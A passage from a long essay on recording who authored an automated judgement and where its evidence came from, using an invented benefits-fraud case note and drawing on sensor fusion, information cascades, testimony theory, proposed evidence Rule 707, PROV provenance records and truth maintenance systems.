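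A 2018 field trial in their review of earlier work found no significant racial difference in arrests between days when analysts chose the hotspots and days when an algorithm did. The result is reassuring about those days, but the trial did not follow the feedback loop over time. In another study, Chapman and colleagues ran PredPol on randomly scattered artificial crimes. Hotspots appeared when the program's results fed back into it, but not when the researchers removed the feedback.

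Knowing where a record came from doesn't reveal crimes that nobody recorded. Akpinar and colleagues, whose work Semsar's team also reviews, simulated crime in Bogotá using only victims' reports, so patrols could not bias the data. The model still predicted too few hotspots in districts where victims seldom went to the police, and attaching a correct source to every record would not have changed that.

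### Rumours in sensor networks

Engineers encountered double counting when they began to connect sensors that share estimates, such as radar stations tracking the same aircraft. They call it "data incest", and it results in overconfidence. *Removal of Data Incest in Multi-agent Social Learning in Social Networks* (2013) attributes data incest to agents counting another agent's information twice because they do not know who has communicated with whom.

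Li (2026), in *State Estimation*, shows how far this can go with only two estimators. Both start with the same reading, which has variance V. A smaller variance means more confidence. The first sends its estimate to the second, which combines it with its own as if the two were independent. Combining independent estimates means adding their precisions (1/variance), so the second estimator's variance becomes V/2. It sends the result back, and the first estimator's variance becomes V/3. With further exchanges, the variance falls to V/5, V/8, V/13 and on towards zero. If the original reading had a typical error of 100 metres, the stated error after five exchanges would be about 28 metres, though the estimated position would not have changed. Li compares this to a rumour that comes to seem true because people keep repeating it.

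Overconfidence also makes it harder to correct a mistake. *A Quarter Century of Covariance Intersection* (Forsling, Noack and Hendeby, 2024) describes a simulation in which a car and a truck track a white van approaching a junction. When the two vehicles combined their estimates as if they were independent, confidence in the shared estimate became so high that new measurements had too little effect on it. When the van turned left, the estimate overshot the turn.

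Suppose the benefits claimant produces a payslip that is five times more probable if the mistake was honest than if it was deliberate. An official who started with a 17% probability of intent should lower it to 4%. An official who had counted the mismatch three times and started at 77% would lower it only to 40%, and might well keep the case open.

There are two main remedies, depending on how much the engineers know about the overlap. If they know exactly what two estimates have in common, they can add the precisions and subtract the shared part:

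1/V = 1/V₁ + 1/V₂ − 1/V₀

Here V₁ and V₂ are the variances of the two estimates, and V₀ is the variance of the information they share. If both estimates are copies of one reading, all three variances are equal and the combined variance correctly equals the original. An official could correct the benefits file in the same way, by dividing the odds of 16 to 19 by 4, the factor that the mismatch and the flag share.

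If engineers do not know the overlap, they can use covariance intersection, which takes a weighted average of the precisions instead of their sum:

1/V = w/V₁ + (1 − w)/V₂, where w is between 0 and 1

Two copies of one reading again give the original variance. If neither input is overconfident, the method guarantees that the combined estimate won't be either, however much the inputs overlap. But it wastes independent information. When estimating a single number, minimising the variance means keeping the more certain estimate and ignoring the other. Combining estimates helps only when they are good at different things, such as when one sensor measures distance well and another measures direction. Even then, in an example from Forsling and colleagues with two independent estimates, the stated variance was twice what it needed to be.

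A partial record of origin recovers some of that loss. In the split covariance intersection filter, a refinement that Li describes, each estimate's uncertainty is divided into a part that may overlap with other estimates and a part known to be independent, and the method is cautious only about the first part. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) recommends preventing the problem, where possible, by having each machine send the difference between its latest measurement and the predicted one instead of its updated estimate. A benefits agency could likewise pass on the two income figures and the claimant's reply, and let the next office draw its own conclusion.

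Engineers can't always keep a full record of where information came from. Forsling and colleagues write that in a network of vehicles, pedestrians and satellites it "quickly becomes impossible" to track which sensor supplied which information. Algorithms that remove data incest exactly work only on some networks, according to *Interactive Sensing in Social Networks* (2013). Far fewer people and systems handle a benefits case, so keeping track should be much easier. Where an old file has no record of origin, an official could take the cautious approach and count only the strongest of the entries that may share a source.

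None of these methods makes the original reading more accurate. If the radar is badly aligned, every station will get the same wrong position, even with a perfect record of where it came from.

### Information cascades

People can also lose information without counting anything twice. In 1992 Banerjee, and separately Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, published economic models in which people decide one after another, each with some private information and able to see everyone's earlier choices. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) reviews the work that followed. Copying others is often sensible, because they may know something useful, but it can stop a group from learning.

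Suppose several officials review the same claimant in turn, and the claimant is equally likely at the start to be honest or deceitful. Each official forms a private impression that is right two times out of three, and sees what earlier officials decided but not why. An official who finds honesty and deceit equally likely follows the private impression.

If the first two officials both decide that the claimant lied, the odds of deceit are 4 to 1. A third official who privately thinks the claimant was honest halves the odds to 2 to 1, and still decides on deceit. The fourth official learns nothing from that decision, because the third would have made it whatever their impression. Every later official faces the same odds and also decides on deceit, a pattern called an information cascade.

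With these numbers, one cascade in five reaches the wrong answer. A reader who sees ten officials in a row conclude there was deceit and treats their decisions as ten independent impressions will calculate odds of 1,024 to 1. The correct odds are 4 to 1, because only the first two decisions carried information.

The officials in this example all reasoned correctly and already knew who had decided what, and in what order, so a record of the decisions would not have helped them. They needed each other's private impressions. If eleven officials had written theirs down before seeing anyone else's decision, the majority would have been wrong about 12% of the time instead of 20%, and more officials would have reduced the error further. If all the officials had relied on the same misleading letter, though, their impressions would not have been independent. Writing them down would have revealed the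 shared source but not supplied a better one.

The reviewers may now be language models. *Interacting Large Language Model Agents. Interpretable Models and Social Learning* (2024) proves that, under its assumptions, such agents end up taking the same action regardless of what they privately observe. Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, tested this with 13 models and 48 new songs. The agents chose songs by title, read the lyrics and decided which to recommend. Only some saw how many recommendations each song already had.

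Separate groups of agents using the same model made nearly the same recommendations overall without the counts, but their recommendations diverged when the counts were shown. The first 30 agents' choices then usually predicted a song's later popularity better than its appeal to agents judging independently did. The recommendations moved about nine times as far from independent judgement as people's choices had in an earlier music experiment, or four times as far when both experiments also ranked the songs by popularity. The comparison is rough, because the people listened to different songs and downloaded them, while the agents read lyrics. More capable models herded less, and GPT-5 came close to the human result when the songs were ranked, so newer models may do better.

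In the ranked version, the prompt told the agents that recommendation counts determined the order of the songs. Twelve of the 13 models still moved further from independent judgement than they had when the order was random.

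## Who can be the author of a machine's judgement

A record of a judgement's provenance can stop a reader from counting it twice, but even a complete record doesn't give the claimant anyone to argue with. The requirement therefore includes an author, who in the rewritten case note was the team leader, Helen Price. Whether Price can answer for the program's estimate depends on what she knew and did, and on why a reader should want a person behind a statement.

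### Two theories of testimony

Philosophers disagree about why it is reasonable to believe what other people say. According to assurance views, a speaker takes responsibility for the truth of what they tell someone, and that responsibility is part of the listener's reason to believe it. Richard Moran defended such a view in *Getting Told and Being Believed* (2005), using a contrast between photographs and drawings that comes from Paul Grice. A photograph of a man at a crime scene is evidence regardless of what anyone meant by showing it, but a drawing of him there is worth little unless the person who drew it vouches for what it depicts.

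On reliability views, whether people can learn from a statement depends on how often statements from that kind of source are true. Jennifer Lackey's *Learning from Words* (2008) gives the example of a teacher who believes in creationism but teaches evolution accurately out of professional duty. The pupils learn about evolution from someone who doesn't believe it. Lackey also objects that an eavesdropper can learn as much from a conversation as the person being addressed, although the speaker has promised the eavesdropper nothing.

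A program's note that says "Claimant deliberately withheld income" reads as if somebody has vouched for it. On an assurance view of testimony, nobody has told the caseworker anything. The caseworker may still use the note as a driver uses a fuel gauge, but can't defend a decision by saying "I was told". On a reliability view, the note doesn't need a speaker, and if the program has known error rates, its note may be better grounds for belief than a colleague's opinion.

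The assurance view explains why the requirement includes an author, and the reliability view explains why it includes a confidence and a record of origin. Someone who accepts only the reliability view could object that the author's name adds nothing to the evidence, and that is roughly right for deciding what to believe about the £300. But the name matters when someone disputes the belief. Sanford Goldberg and Benjamin McMyler both argue that a listener who is challenged may pass the challenge back to the speaker. In Michigan, a lawyer who tried this with a fraud finding would not have reached anyone who had judged the case.

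In *AI Assertion*, Patrick Butlin and Emanuel Viebahn set two conditions that a program would have to meet to make an assertion itself. Its outputs must have the function of describing the world, and the people it deals with must be able to sanction it. They argue that a language model trained for accuracy may meet the first condition but not the second. A developer can retrain a model or switch it off, but it is doubtful that this harms the model in the way that losing a job or a reputation harms a person. Butlin and Viebahn also discuss proxy assertion, in which a person uses a model's words to make their own claim. An official could adopt the case note as an assertion in this way, but only by taking responsibility for what it says.

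### The difference between a name and a judgement

*The Decision No One Authored* (Walton, 2026) separates attribution from answerability, two problems that the word "responsibility" tends to hide. In its example, a company's software learns from old hiring records to rank job applicants by predicted "high performance", and a recruiter uses the ranking to decide whom to interview. The recruiter can overrule the ranking at any time, and the company can trace every decision to the person who approved it, which solves the problem of attribution. The problem of answerability remains because the recruiter never looked at what the software counted as merit, and so never judged whether it was a good standard.

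Walton argues that without such a judgement, holding the recruiter responsible is scapegoating. The recruiter failed to examine the "evaluative frame", meaning the choice of what to predict and what counts as a good result. For the benefits program, the frame might be the decision to predict which claimants past officials had sanctioned and to call the result "deliberate". Walton wants somebody to exercise judgement in setting the system's purpose, setting the standard its outputs must meet, checking those outputs, deciding whether to act on them, and choosing the final wording.

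Taken literally, this requires too much of any one official. A magistrate who applies a statute did not choose its purposes either, and nobody thinks the magistrate is a scapegoat for having to defend the ruling. But a legislature answers for the statute's content, and the magistrate can read it and explain how it applies. Perhaps nobody in the benefits office can do the same with the program's rule. Walton's more useful suggestion is to ask who settled each point, and whether they settled it in advance for everyone or reconsidered it in the case at hand.

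### Four candidates

Four parties could plausibly be the author of the benefits note. A good candidate could have known the grounds for the judgement, could have judged otherwise, and can correct the record.

| Candidate | Could they know the grounds? | Could they have judged otherwise? | Can they correct the record? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer | They know the method and the test results, but not the claimant's circumstances. | Only about the general rule | They can fix the program, but usually not the agency's files. |
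| The agency | Yes, if it keeps records and its contract gives it access to the program | Yes. It chose what to automate and when to act on the result. | Yes, and it can repay the claimant. |
| The operator who runs the program | Only what went in and what came out | No | Only by reporting a faulty run |
| The official who adopts the output | Yes, if they can open the sources and speak to the claimant | Yes on paper, but perhaps not in the time they have | Yes, if other offices must act on the correction |

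A developer judges people in advance. Whoever wrote the Michigan rule that an unreturned form meant fraud judged thousands of people without knowing any of them. They could be asked to defend the rule, but not to explain why a particular woman failed to reply. The developer of a learned model is in a weaker position, since nobody wrote the rule that the model applies. Software that explains its outputs doesn't change this because, as Walton points out, the ability to explain results doesn't make a system answerable when someone acts on them.

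The operator is the weakest candidate. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules gives the example of a witness who presents a facial recognition match but only "pressed the button" and has no idea how the system works. Such a witness can usefully confirm which photograph went into the system, but does not know whether the match is right.

The agency is the strongest candidate for repaying money and correcting records. It can repay the £300 and order every office to amend its files, and it will still exist after the caseworker has moved to another job. However, an agency can give reasons only through people, and in a large agency it is often hard to tell who made a decision. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands. The official who adopts the output is the only candidate likely to meet the claimant, or to find out that the employer had reported a bonus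 early.

It therefore makes sense to divide the authorship. The agency should answer for the general claim that a mismatch suggests intent, and for the consequences if the judgement is wrong. The official should answer for the claim that this claimant acted deliberately.

Helen Price's note does not meet this standard. According to the note, nobody has asked the claimant about the difference and no caseworker has changed the program's wording. Her name makes the note traceable, but nothing in it shows that she judged anything. She could fix that by adding a line on which documents she opened, which innocent explanations she considered and why she rejected them. If she can't write that line, the note should name only the agency and state that no official has judged the case.

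### Signatures and blame

Officials often sign judgements they have not made. Michigan's fraud notices, for example, carried the director's name under the words "authorized by". In 2023, ProPublica reported that doctors at the American health insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 payment requests over two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, after software had flagged a mismatch between the diagnosis and the treatment. Each rejection had a qualified doctor's name on it, but 1.2 seconds is too short to read a patient's file. Cigna disputed the report's account of the process.

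Workload alone can turn a signature into a formality. If Price receives 230 notes a week and spends two minutes on each, she needs 7 hours and 40 minutes, about a full working day. Phoning each claimant for 15 minutes would take more than 57 hours. An agency that gives her one day a week for the task has in effect decided that she won't phone anyone, whatever its policy on human review.

American criminal courts limit when one forensic expert can testify in place of another. In *Smith v. Arizona* (2024), the prosecution called an expert to present a drug test that another analyst had carried out. According to the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' summary, the Supreme Court held that disclosing the absent analyst's testimonial statements to the jury violated the defendant's right to confront witnesses. Most lower courts since then appear to have gone further and barred the substitute from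 even relying on such a report. A substitute may understand the results but cannot say what happened during the test.

A nominal author can also come to harm. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish introduced the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, this person absorbs the blame and protects the reputation of the system and its makers. One of Elish's cases is the 1979 nuclear accident at Three Mile Island, when a valve stuck open and cooling water escaped. The operators thought the valve was closed because a light on the control panel had gone out, but this meant only that the valve had received the signal to close. The designers had presented an inference as an observation, much as the case note does, and the operators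 took much of the blame.

Elish also discusses the loss of Air France flight 447 in 2009. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and pilots with little practice at flying by hand at that altitude suddenly had to do it. The crew made serious errors, but Elish argues that the automation had created the conditions for them, and that an account focusing on the pilots leaves this out.

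This is a serious problem for attributable inference, because a rule that every judgement must carry a name gives institutions a reason to name whoever is easiest to blame, and that is a junior caseworker. Walton predicts that when nobody has exercised judgement, responsibility will fall on whoever is least able to refuse it. The EU's AI Act tries to prevent something similar by requiring that the people who oversee high-risk systems have the necessary competence, training and authority. For the case note, the safeguard would be to let officials decline authorship. If Price can't see the sources or change the outcome, she should be able to refuse to sign the note without penalty, and the agency would have to answer for the note instead.

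### Cross-examining a program

Under the long-standing hearsay rule, a witness generally may not repeat someone's out-of-court statement to prove that it is true. The original speaker might have lied, misremembered, misperceived or been ambiguous, and the other side cannot test this by cross-examination. The American rules limit hearsay to statements made by a "person", so a machine's output falls outside the definition.

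In *United States v. Lizarraga-Tirado* (2015), a defendant accused of re-entering the United States illegally said that officers had arrested him on the Mexican side of the border. Prosecutors used a Google Earth image with a digital pin on the American side, at the coordinates an officer had recorded. The appeals court said that the pin would have been hearsay if someone had placed and labelled it by hand. Because the program had placed it automatically from the coordinates, no person had asserted anything and the hearsay rule did not apply. A program's conclusion that a claimant lied would escape the rule for the same reason, but it is much harder to check than a pin, which can easily be compared with another map.

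In *Machine Testimony* (2017), the law professor Andrea Roth argued that courts should stop treating machine outputs as mere objects. Some machines only record or transmit what people say, and others help people to observe, as a telescope does. But when jurors have to trust a machine's own claim, Roth argued, they need a way to test its credibility. A program can mislead because of how someone designed it, because it learned something wrong, because it analyses the data badly or because its output is ambiguous.

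Since a program can't take an oath or answer questions in court, Roth proposed other safeguards. Developers could submit software for independent testing before it is used in a case. The opposing side could get access before trial, run the program with different inputs or assumptions, and see its earlier outputs on the same matter. Judges could instruct juries about particular weaknesses or, for some kinds of output, require corroboration. With access, the benefits claimant could check whether the program still outputs "deliberate" if the employer's return is dated a month later. That would probably be more informative than questioning a team leader who had never seen the program's code.

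A second program can also serve as a check. When Oral Hillary was tried for murder in New York, two programs for interpreting mixed DNA samples disagreed about whether the evidence supported a link to him. The judge excluded the result that favoured the prosecution, and Hillary was acquitted in 2016. If the court had seen only one program's result, it would have had no sign that the answer depended on the choice of software.

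Jeffrey Bellin would instead extend the definition of hearsay to cover statements by AI, according to the abstract in Solum. The hearsay rule's many exceptions would still admit some of these statements, and Bellin thinks the exceptions are well suited to separating acceptable AI evidence from unacceptable. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules disagrees, and considers hearsay law a poor fit because its remedy is cross-examination. Bellin's approach would at least work well on the case note. An agency would probably offer the note under the business records exception, which covers routine records made by, or with information from, someone with knowledge of the matter. The employer knew what it had paid the claimant, but nobody who contributed to the note knew why the £300 was missing.

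### Proposed Rule 707

The advisory committee chose to treat AI output like expert opinion. Under Rule 702, American courts already require expert witnesses to show that their methods are reliable, including when they rely on AI. The rule does not clearly cover AI output offered without an expert, so a party could avoid the reliability test by leaving the expert out.

The committee published its proposed Rule 707 for comment in August 2025. The original text applied the standards of Rule 702 to "machine-generated" evidence offered without an expert, if the same conclusion would have counted as expert testimony coming from a human. It exempted "simple scientific instruments". After the comments came in, the committee produced a narrower draft that covers only artificial intelligence and drops the exemption. The party offering the output would have to show that:

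1. it will help the judge or jury;
2. it rests on sufficient facts or data;
3. it comes from reliable principles and methods;
4. it reflects a reliable application of those methods to the case.

Points 2 to 4 would ordinarily require an expert, but in "exceptional circumstances" a court could accept other proof, such as convincing validation studies. The accompanying note suggests that judges ask whether the training data represent the population in the case, whether anyone has tested the system in similar conditions, what records it keeps, and whether someone else can reproduce the output. If nobody can explain how the system reached its result, the court should usually exclude that result unless an expert can show how the system was trained and that its error rate is low.

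Under this rule, an expert would be an author of only part of the judgement. The expert would vouch for the method and could be cross-examined about it before the judge, but need not have formed a view of the defendant. An expert would not always have to appear before the jury. The note concedes that "the inability to cross-examine is a concern" and recommends telling jurors not to assume that evidence is reliable because a machine produced it. Lawyers for Civil Justice (LCJ), a coalition of companies and defence lawyers, also asks in *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee on Evidence* whether anyone can properly test such evidence at trial without a sponsoring expert to question.

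Of the 59 written comments received by the deadline, three supported the original rule without reservation, 27 supported it with changes and 27 opposed it. The American College of Trial Lawyers endorsed the rule, arguing that AI outputs often function like expert testimony. The American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association said that parties were already presenting AI evidence without experts, especially in criminal cases. According to the law firm Proskauer, the Justice Department thought that Rule 702 already covered AI evidence and that the proposal addressed a speculative need. In testimony at a January 2026 hearing of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), the proposal was also criticized for borrowing the vocabulary of human expertise instead of setting standards for machines.

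Some opponents feared that the rule would have the opposite of its intended effect. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a pro-business legal group, argued that the text would probably encourage unreliable evidence, and several commenters worried that it would let parties introduce AI evidence without an expert. Roth replied that "the status quo already allows this", as quoted in Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*. Roth seems to be right about current law, but lawyers may still offer such evidence more often once a rule formally provides for it, since few have noticed that they already can.

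When the committee postponed the rule in May 2026, it kept the revised draft, which would need another round of public comment, and planned to consult technologists and lawyers in the autumn. It reported this to its parent body, the Standing Committee, for the June meeting. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that no version could take effect for more than three years.

It is unclear what happened to Rule 707 at the committee's next meeting, on 15 October in Boston. A day later, IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI Deepfake* (2026) described judges as still considering changes to the evidence rules, but the article was about forged evidence, which a separate draft rule covers. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the AI project. Bellin's abstract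 overstates what happened in May by saying that the proposal did not survive public comment. The Standing Committee meets again on 5 January 2027, according to PolicyRisk's *Judicial Committee Schedules Another Meeting on Evidence Rules*.

Even if the rule took effect, it would not cover most of the cases that matter here. It would apply to federal trials, but benefits decisions happen in offices and administrative hearings, where evidence rules are usually looser. It would also apply only to evidence that is "a product of artificial intelligence". If a caseworker testified that the agency had stopped a payment because of withheld income, the testimony would seem to describe a human decision, and the court might never learn that the reason came from a program.

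### When the machine judges better

Suppose a program is right in 900 of 1,000 cases. Officials review all of them and overrule the program in 100. In 40 of those they correct an error, but in the other 60 they replace a right answer with a wrong one, so the number of correct results falls from 900 to 880. The figures are invented, but the situation is plausible. It supports the serious objection that when the machine judges better than the official, calling the official the author is a fiction, and one that makes the results worse if the official takes the role seriously.

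The best reply is that an author has to answer for a judgement and correct it, which does not require being a better judge than the program. Walton argues that authorship is owed whether or not the machine is right. When 900 of 1,000 results are correct, 100 people still have a wrong judgement on file. The program can't find them by rechecking the same data, since it would probably give the same answers. Someone has to read the payslip a claimant sends in, decide whether it changes the result, and tell the other offices. Price could do all of this without replacing the program's 60% with her own guess.

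She could also give good reasons for relying on it, such as that the program has a strong record on similar cases, that she checked both income figures, and that it predicts what the agency actually needs to know. But such checks are hard to keep up. Walton notes that a good track record makes deference reasonable, so people stop feeling the need to check, and compares this to the *Challenger* space shuttle, where each time a component exceeded its tested limits and returned safely, the next launch looked safer.

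The reply is weaker if Price can offer only the program's track record. If a claimant asked "why do you think I lied?", Price could answer only that the program is usually right about people with similar files. Courts accept comparable reasons from experts who rely on error rates, but this one gives the claimant little to dispute. Access to the program would help, because the claimant could show that a corrected date or figure changes the result.

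Walton allows that a sufficiently capable system might one day be an author itself. For now, if an official can neither improve on the program nor explain its result, it would be more honest for the agency to be the sole author. The agency should then have to justify using the program, hear the claimant's objections and pay for the mistakes, without naming as author an employee who had no real say.

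## How the origin of a judgement is recorded, and what the law requires

An agency responsible for a program's note may have to find out, years later, what the note was based on and which other entries depend on it. A label such as "Source: income-matching program" is not enough for that. Someone has to store the links between entries in a form that software can follow, and the links have to stay intact when the file moves to another office.

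### The case note in PROV

W3C's provenance model, *Prov-dm*, has three basic types. An entity is anything whose history somebody wants to record, such as a document or a figure. An activity happens over a period of time and uses or produces entities. An agent bears some responsibility for an entity, an activity or another agent's actions. In the model's notation, the invented benefits note and the payment stop that followed it look like this (names beginning with "ex:" belong to the example, not to the standard):

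```
entity(ex:payrollReturn, [ ex:date="5 April", ex:amount="1450" ])
entity(ex:declaration, [ ex:date="31 March", ex:amount="1150" ])
entity(ex:note, [ ex:claim="deliberate", ex:probability="0.60" ])
entity(ex:stopRecord, [ ex:date="9 April" ])

activity(ex:matchRun, [ ex:date="8 April" ])
activity(ex:stopPayment, [ ex:date="9 April" ])

agent(ex:program, [ prov:type='prov:SoftwareAgent' ])
agent(ex:agency, [ prov:type='prov:Organization' ])

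used(ex:matchRun, ex:payrollReturn)
used(ex:matchRun, ex:declaration)
wasGeneratedBy(ex:note, ex:matchRun)
wasDerivedFrom(ex:note, ex:payrollReturn)
wasDerivedFrom(ex:note, ex:declaration)
wasAssociatedWith(ex:matchRun, ex:program)
actedOnBehalfOf(ex:program, ex:agency)
wasAttributedTo(ex:note, ex:agency)

used(ex:stopPayment, ex:note)
wasGeneratedBy(ex:stopRecord, ex:stopPayment)
wasDerivedFrom(ex:stopRecord, ex:note)
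```

An official who finds both the note and the stopped payment can trace them to the same two income figures and avoid counting those figures twice. Software could warn the reader whenever two entries in a file share a source.

The record attributes the note to the agency because nothing shows that Helen Price judged the claimant. If she later opened the documents and agreed, the agency could add her review as another activity and her version of the note as a revision of the first.

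PROV alone doesn't guarantee an author, though. Running software can be an agent, so a record that names only the program as responsible is valid. An agency would need its own rule that every note must be traceable to a person or an organisation. The standard also has no term for the probability that a claim is true, so "ex:probability" is a local invention that another agency's software might ignore.

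Derivation is hard to record correctly because something can be used in an activity without affecting the result. *Prov-dm* gives the example of a painter who mixes some paint while making a picture but never puts it on the canvas, so the picture isn't derived from that paint. The standard lets whoever writes the record decide which inputs mattered. Suppose the benefits program loads the claimant's whole file, including an old sanction. A record that lists only the two income figures would be valid PROV whether or not the sanction affected the result.

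A record may also be written late, for instance if the agency adds a manager's name only after the claimant complains. PROV lets an institution expose this by storing a set of provenance statements as an entity with its own history, which shows who wrote the statements and when.

### Withdrawing a premise

An institution can mark a PROV entity, such as the payroll return, as invalid, but PROV is only a format for descriptions, so the note derived from the return would not change. Researchers in artificial intelligence worked on the problem of updating such conclusions in the 1970s. In 1979 Jon Doyle published a "truth maintenance system", a program that stores each belief with the reasons for it and updates the beliefs when the reasons change.

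Doyle (1992), in *Reason Maintenance and Belief Revision*, sets out the design. Each reason has a list of beliefs that must be present, a list of beliefs that must be absent, and a conclusion. The system holds a conclusion only if a chain of valid reasons leads to it from basic beliefs, without going in a circle. For the benefits claimant, the reasons might be:

1. If the employer paid £1,450 and the claimant declared £1,150, the figures conflict.
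2. If the figures conflict and no innocent explanation is on file, the claimant acted deliberately.
3. If the claimant acted deliberately, the agency may withhold payment.

Suppose the employer sends a correction because £300 of the March figure was a bonus it paid in April. Or suppose the employer's figure stands, but the claimant shows that £1,150 was the take-home pay.

| Belief | At first | After the employer's correction | After the claimant's explanation |
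|---|---|---|---|
| The employer paid £1,450 in March | Held | Dropped | Held |
| The claimant declared £1,150 | Held | Held | Held |
| The figures conflict | Held | Dropped | Held |
| There is an innocent explanation | Not held | Not held | Held |
| The claimant acted deliberately | Held | Dropped | Dropped |
| The agency may withhold payment | Held | Dropped | Dropped |
| Payment stopped on 9 April | Held | Held | Held |

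The official enters one change, and the system derives the others. The last row stays because it is based on the agency's payment ledger, and the payment did stop. The reason for stopping it is now gone, so the agency can see that it owes the claimant money.

The ban on circular support matters when several offices share findings. Suppose a housing office read the note and marked the claimant as dishonest, and the benefits agency then cited that mark as a second reason for its own finding. In an ordinary file, the mark would remain after the employer's correction and seem to confirm the finding. Doyle's system would drop both the mark and the finding, because each was supported only by the other. It would keep the finding if there were separate support, such as an email in which the claimant describes hiding the money.

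Doyle's system treats every belief as either held or not held, so it can work with only one version of events at a time. *An Assumption-based TMS* (de Kleer, 1986) describes a system that labels each belief with the sets of assumptions it depends on, so it can keep conflicting accounts at the same time. One use was finding faults in electronic circuits. A program assumes that every component works and predicts what a meter should read. If the reading is different, at least one of the assumptions behind the prediction must be false, and the system records those assumptions as a "nogood", a set that cannot all be true.

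An income mismatch has the same structure. When the two figures differ, the employer's return is wrong, the claimant misunderstood the form, or the claimant answered dishonestly. The mismatch alone doesn't show which. Recording "deliberately withheld income" assumes the third explanation, and Michigan's program did much the same whenever somebody failed to reply. De Kleer's method would have kept all three explanations open until other evidence ruled one out.

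Neither system handles probabilities as the case note requires. Without the payroll return, the 60% estimate should go back to 20%, the share of deliberate concealers among the claimants the agency checks, rather than be deleted. An agency would therefore have to recalculate its estimates as well as delete conclusions that have lost their support.

The philosopher Peter Gärdenfors objected that keeping track of the sources of beliefs takes far more effort than it is worth, because people seldom have to withdraw the grounds for a belief. Doyle replied that Gärdenfors had not analysed how much effort it takes. Without "unless" conditions like the one in reason 2, the updating time grows at worst with the cube of the number of beliefs, and is usually much shorter. Gärdenfors preferred to rank beliefs by how reluctant a person should be to give them up, but somebody has to update the ranking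 too. Doyle argued that updating it should take about as much effort if it contains all the information that the reasons did.

A benefits file with a few dozen entries takes very little computing, and the main burden is the staff time needed to enter the reasons. Gärdenfors's point is sensible for everyday beliefs, such as where the post office is, but much weaker for an agency like Michigan's, which had to review tens of thousands of findings. Doyle accepts that people rarely remember why they came to believe something, which is a good argument for writing the reasons down.

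### Labels on health records

Hospitals may end up using a simpler method. In January 2026, HL7, a body that sets standards for health data, put to a vote a draft guide on marking AI-influenced data in FHIR, a common format for exchanging medical records. According to HL7's *General Guidance*, the simplest option is a tag called AIAST, short for "Artificial Intelligence asserted". Software can put it on a whole record or on one field. In one example, it marks only a coded diagnosis, a bloodstream infection with *Staphylococcus aureus*.

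The tag covers any influence by any kind of AI, which limits its usefulness. HL7 describes a doctor who receives a PDF of laboratory results, which an AI system turns into structured records. All of those records get the tag, including a blood sugar result that a laboratory measured and the AI system only copied. A diagnosis that the system inferred would get the same tag. If hospitals use AI for most of their transcription, doctors will see the tag nearly everywhere and have little reason to pay attention to it. The tag also doesn't show whether a clinician reviewed the output, and HL7 is testing extra codes for that.

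A more elaborate option is a separate provenance record. HL7's fullest example identifies the AI system, the documents it received, the prompt, the clinician who supplied the prompt and the human who verified the output. This is close to what the benefits note needs, but it doesn't include a probability. It also labels the AI system the "author" and the human the "verifier", whereas attributable inference would require the author to be the human or the hospital.

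HL7 warns that such a record is very long and that keeping it may not be justified after a model's first period of use. That may be right if the purpose is to improve the model, but patients who want to dispute a diagnosis may well do so years later.

### A sales system that infers reasons

*Split the Labor* (Wu, 2026) describes software already in use that infers something close to motive: it reads recorded sales conversations and works out, among other things, why a company lost a deal. A language model reads each conversation separately and returns either one reason or a statement that there is too little evidence. A fixed rule then adds up the answers and fills in the sales record.

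Three rules protect the people whose work the records describe. The software writes only into empty fields, so it never replaces what a human has entered. It flags every value as machine-generated. It also links each value to the conversations that support it, so that a salesperson can dispute a particular inference. These are good rules, but Wu has not studied how the outputs affect decisions, and does not claim that anyone uses the links or treats a flagged value as evidence rather than a settled conclusion.

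An empty field was also informative, because it meant nobody had established the reason. In a test on 33 closed deals, about 77% of the reasons given by the version Wu recommends were correct. But the test left out every deal where nobody could tell the reason, so it can't measure how often the software fills a field it should have left blank.

Linking only to supporting conversations leaves out part of the evidence. Suppose a program reading a conversation reports a certain reason 90% of the time when it is the true one and 20% of the time when it isn't, and the reason applies to one deal in five. Wu calculates that if two conversations out of three point to the reason, the probability that it is true is 39%. If two out of six do, the probability is only about 0.1%, because the other four should have revealed the reason but did not. Both records would show the same two links. The calculation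 assumes that the conversations are independent and that failing to find the reason in a conversation is evidence against it, which will not always be so. But a record of origin should at least list the conversations in which the program found no support. Wu points out that the rule in Wu's own system ignores them.

The inferred reasons also feed a second model, which forecasts whether deals will succeed. Wu warns that late conversations often include the outcome, so the "reason" may give the second model the answer. A flag for human readers helps with this only if the people who build the second model pay attention to it.

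### Grading the source and the claim separately

Intelligence officers had a way of recording the origin of a report long before they had software. In the system often called the Admiralty code, which NATO forces use, an officer gives each report a letter from A to F for how reliable the source has been, and a number from 1 to 6 for how credible the information is. F and 6 mean that the officer can't judge. An implausible rumour from a usually reliable source might be rated B5.

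British police use a similar scheme called 3x5x2, which has three grades for the source, five for the information and two codes for how others may share it. The information grade depends mainly on how the source knows the information. Four of the grades cover information the source knew directly, knew indirectly with corroboration, knew indirectly without corroboration, or knew in a way that can't be determined. The fifth is for information suspected to be false. The regulation that governs Europol, the EU's police agency, also requires it to grade source and information separately.

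This would suit the case note well. The employer is a reliable source on wages and knows directly what it paid. The program may be just as reliable at comparing two figures, but it has no direct information about why they differ. If it were graded only as "reliable", readers would extend the trust it has earned in arithmetic to its use of the word "deliberately".

The Admiralty code gives its top credibility mark only to information that other, independent sources confirm. If a note in a person's file led to a stopped payment, the stopped payment would not count as independent confirmation of the note. An officer can apply that rule only if the file shows where each entry came from.

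People find it hard to grade the source and the content separately. In a 1968 study for the US Army, Baker, McKendry and Mace found that the two ratings usually moved together. The grades are also expressed in words, such as "probably true", which two officers may understand quite differently.

### How records of origin get lost

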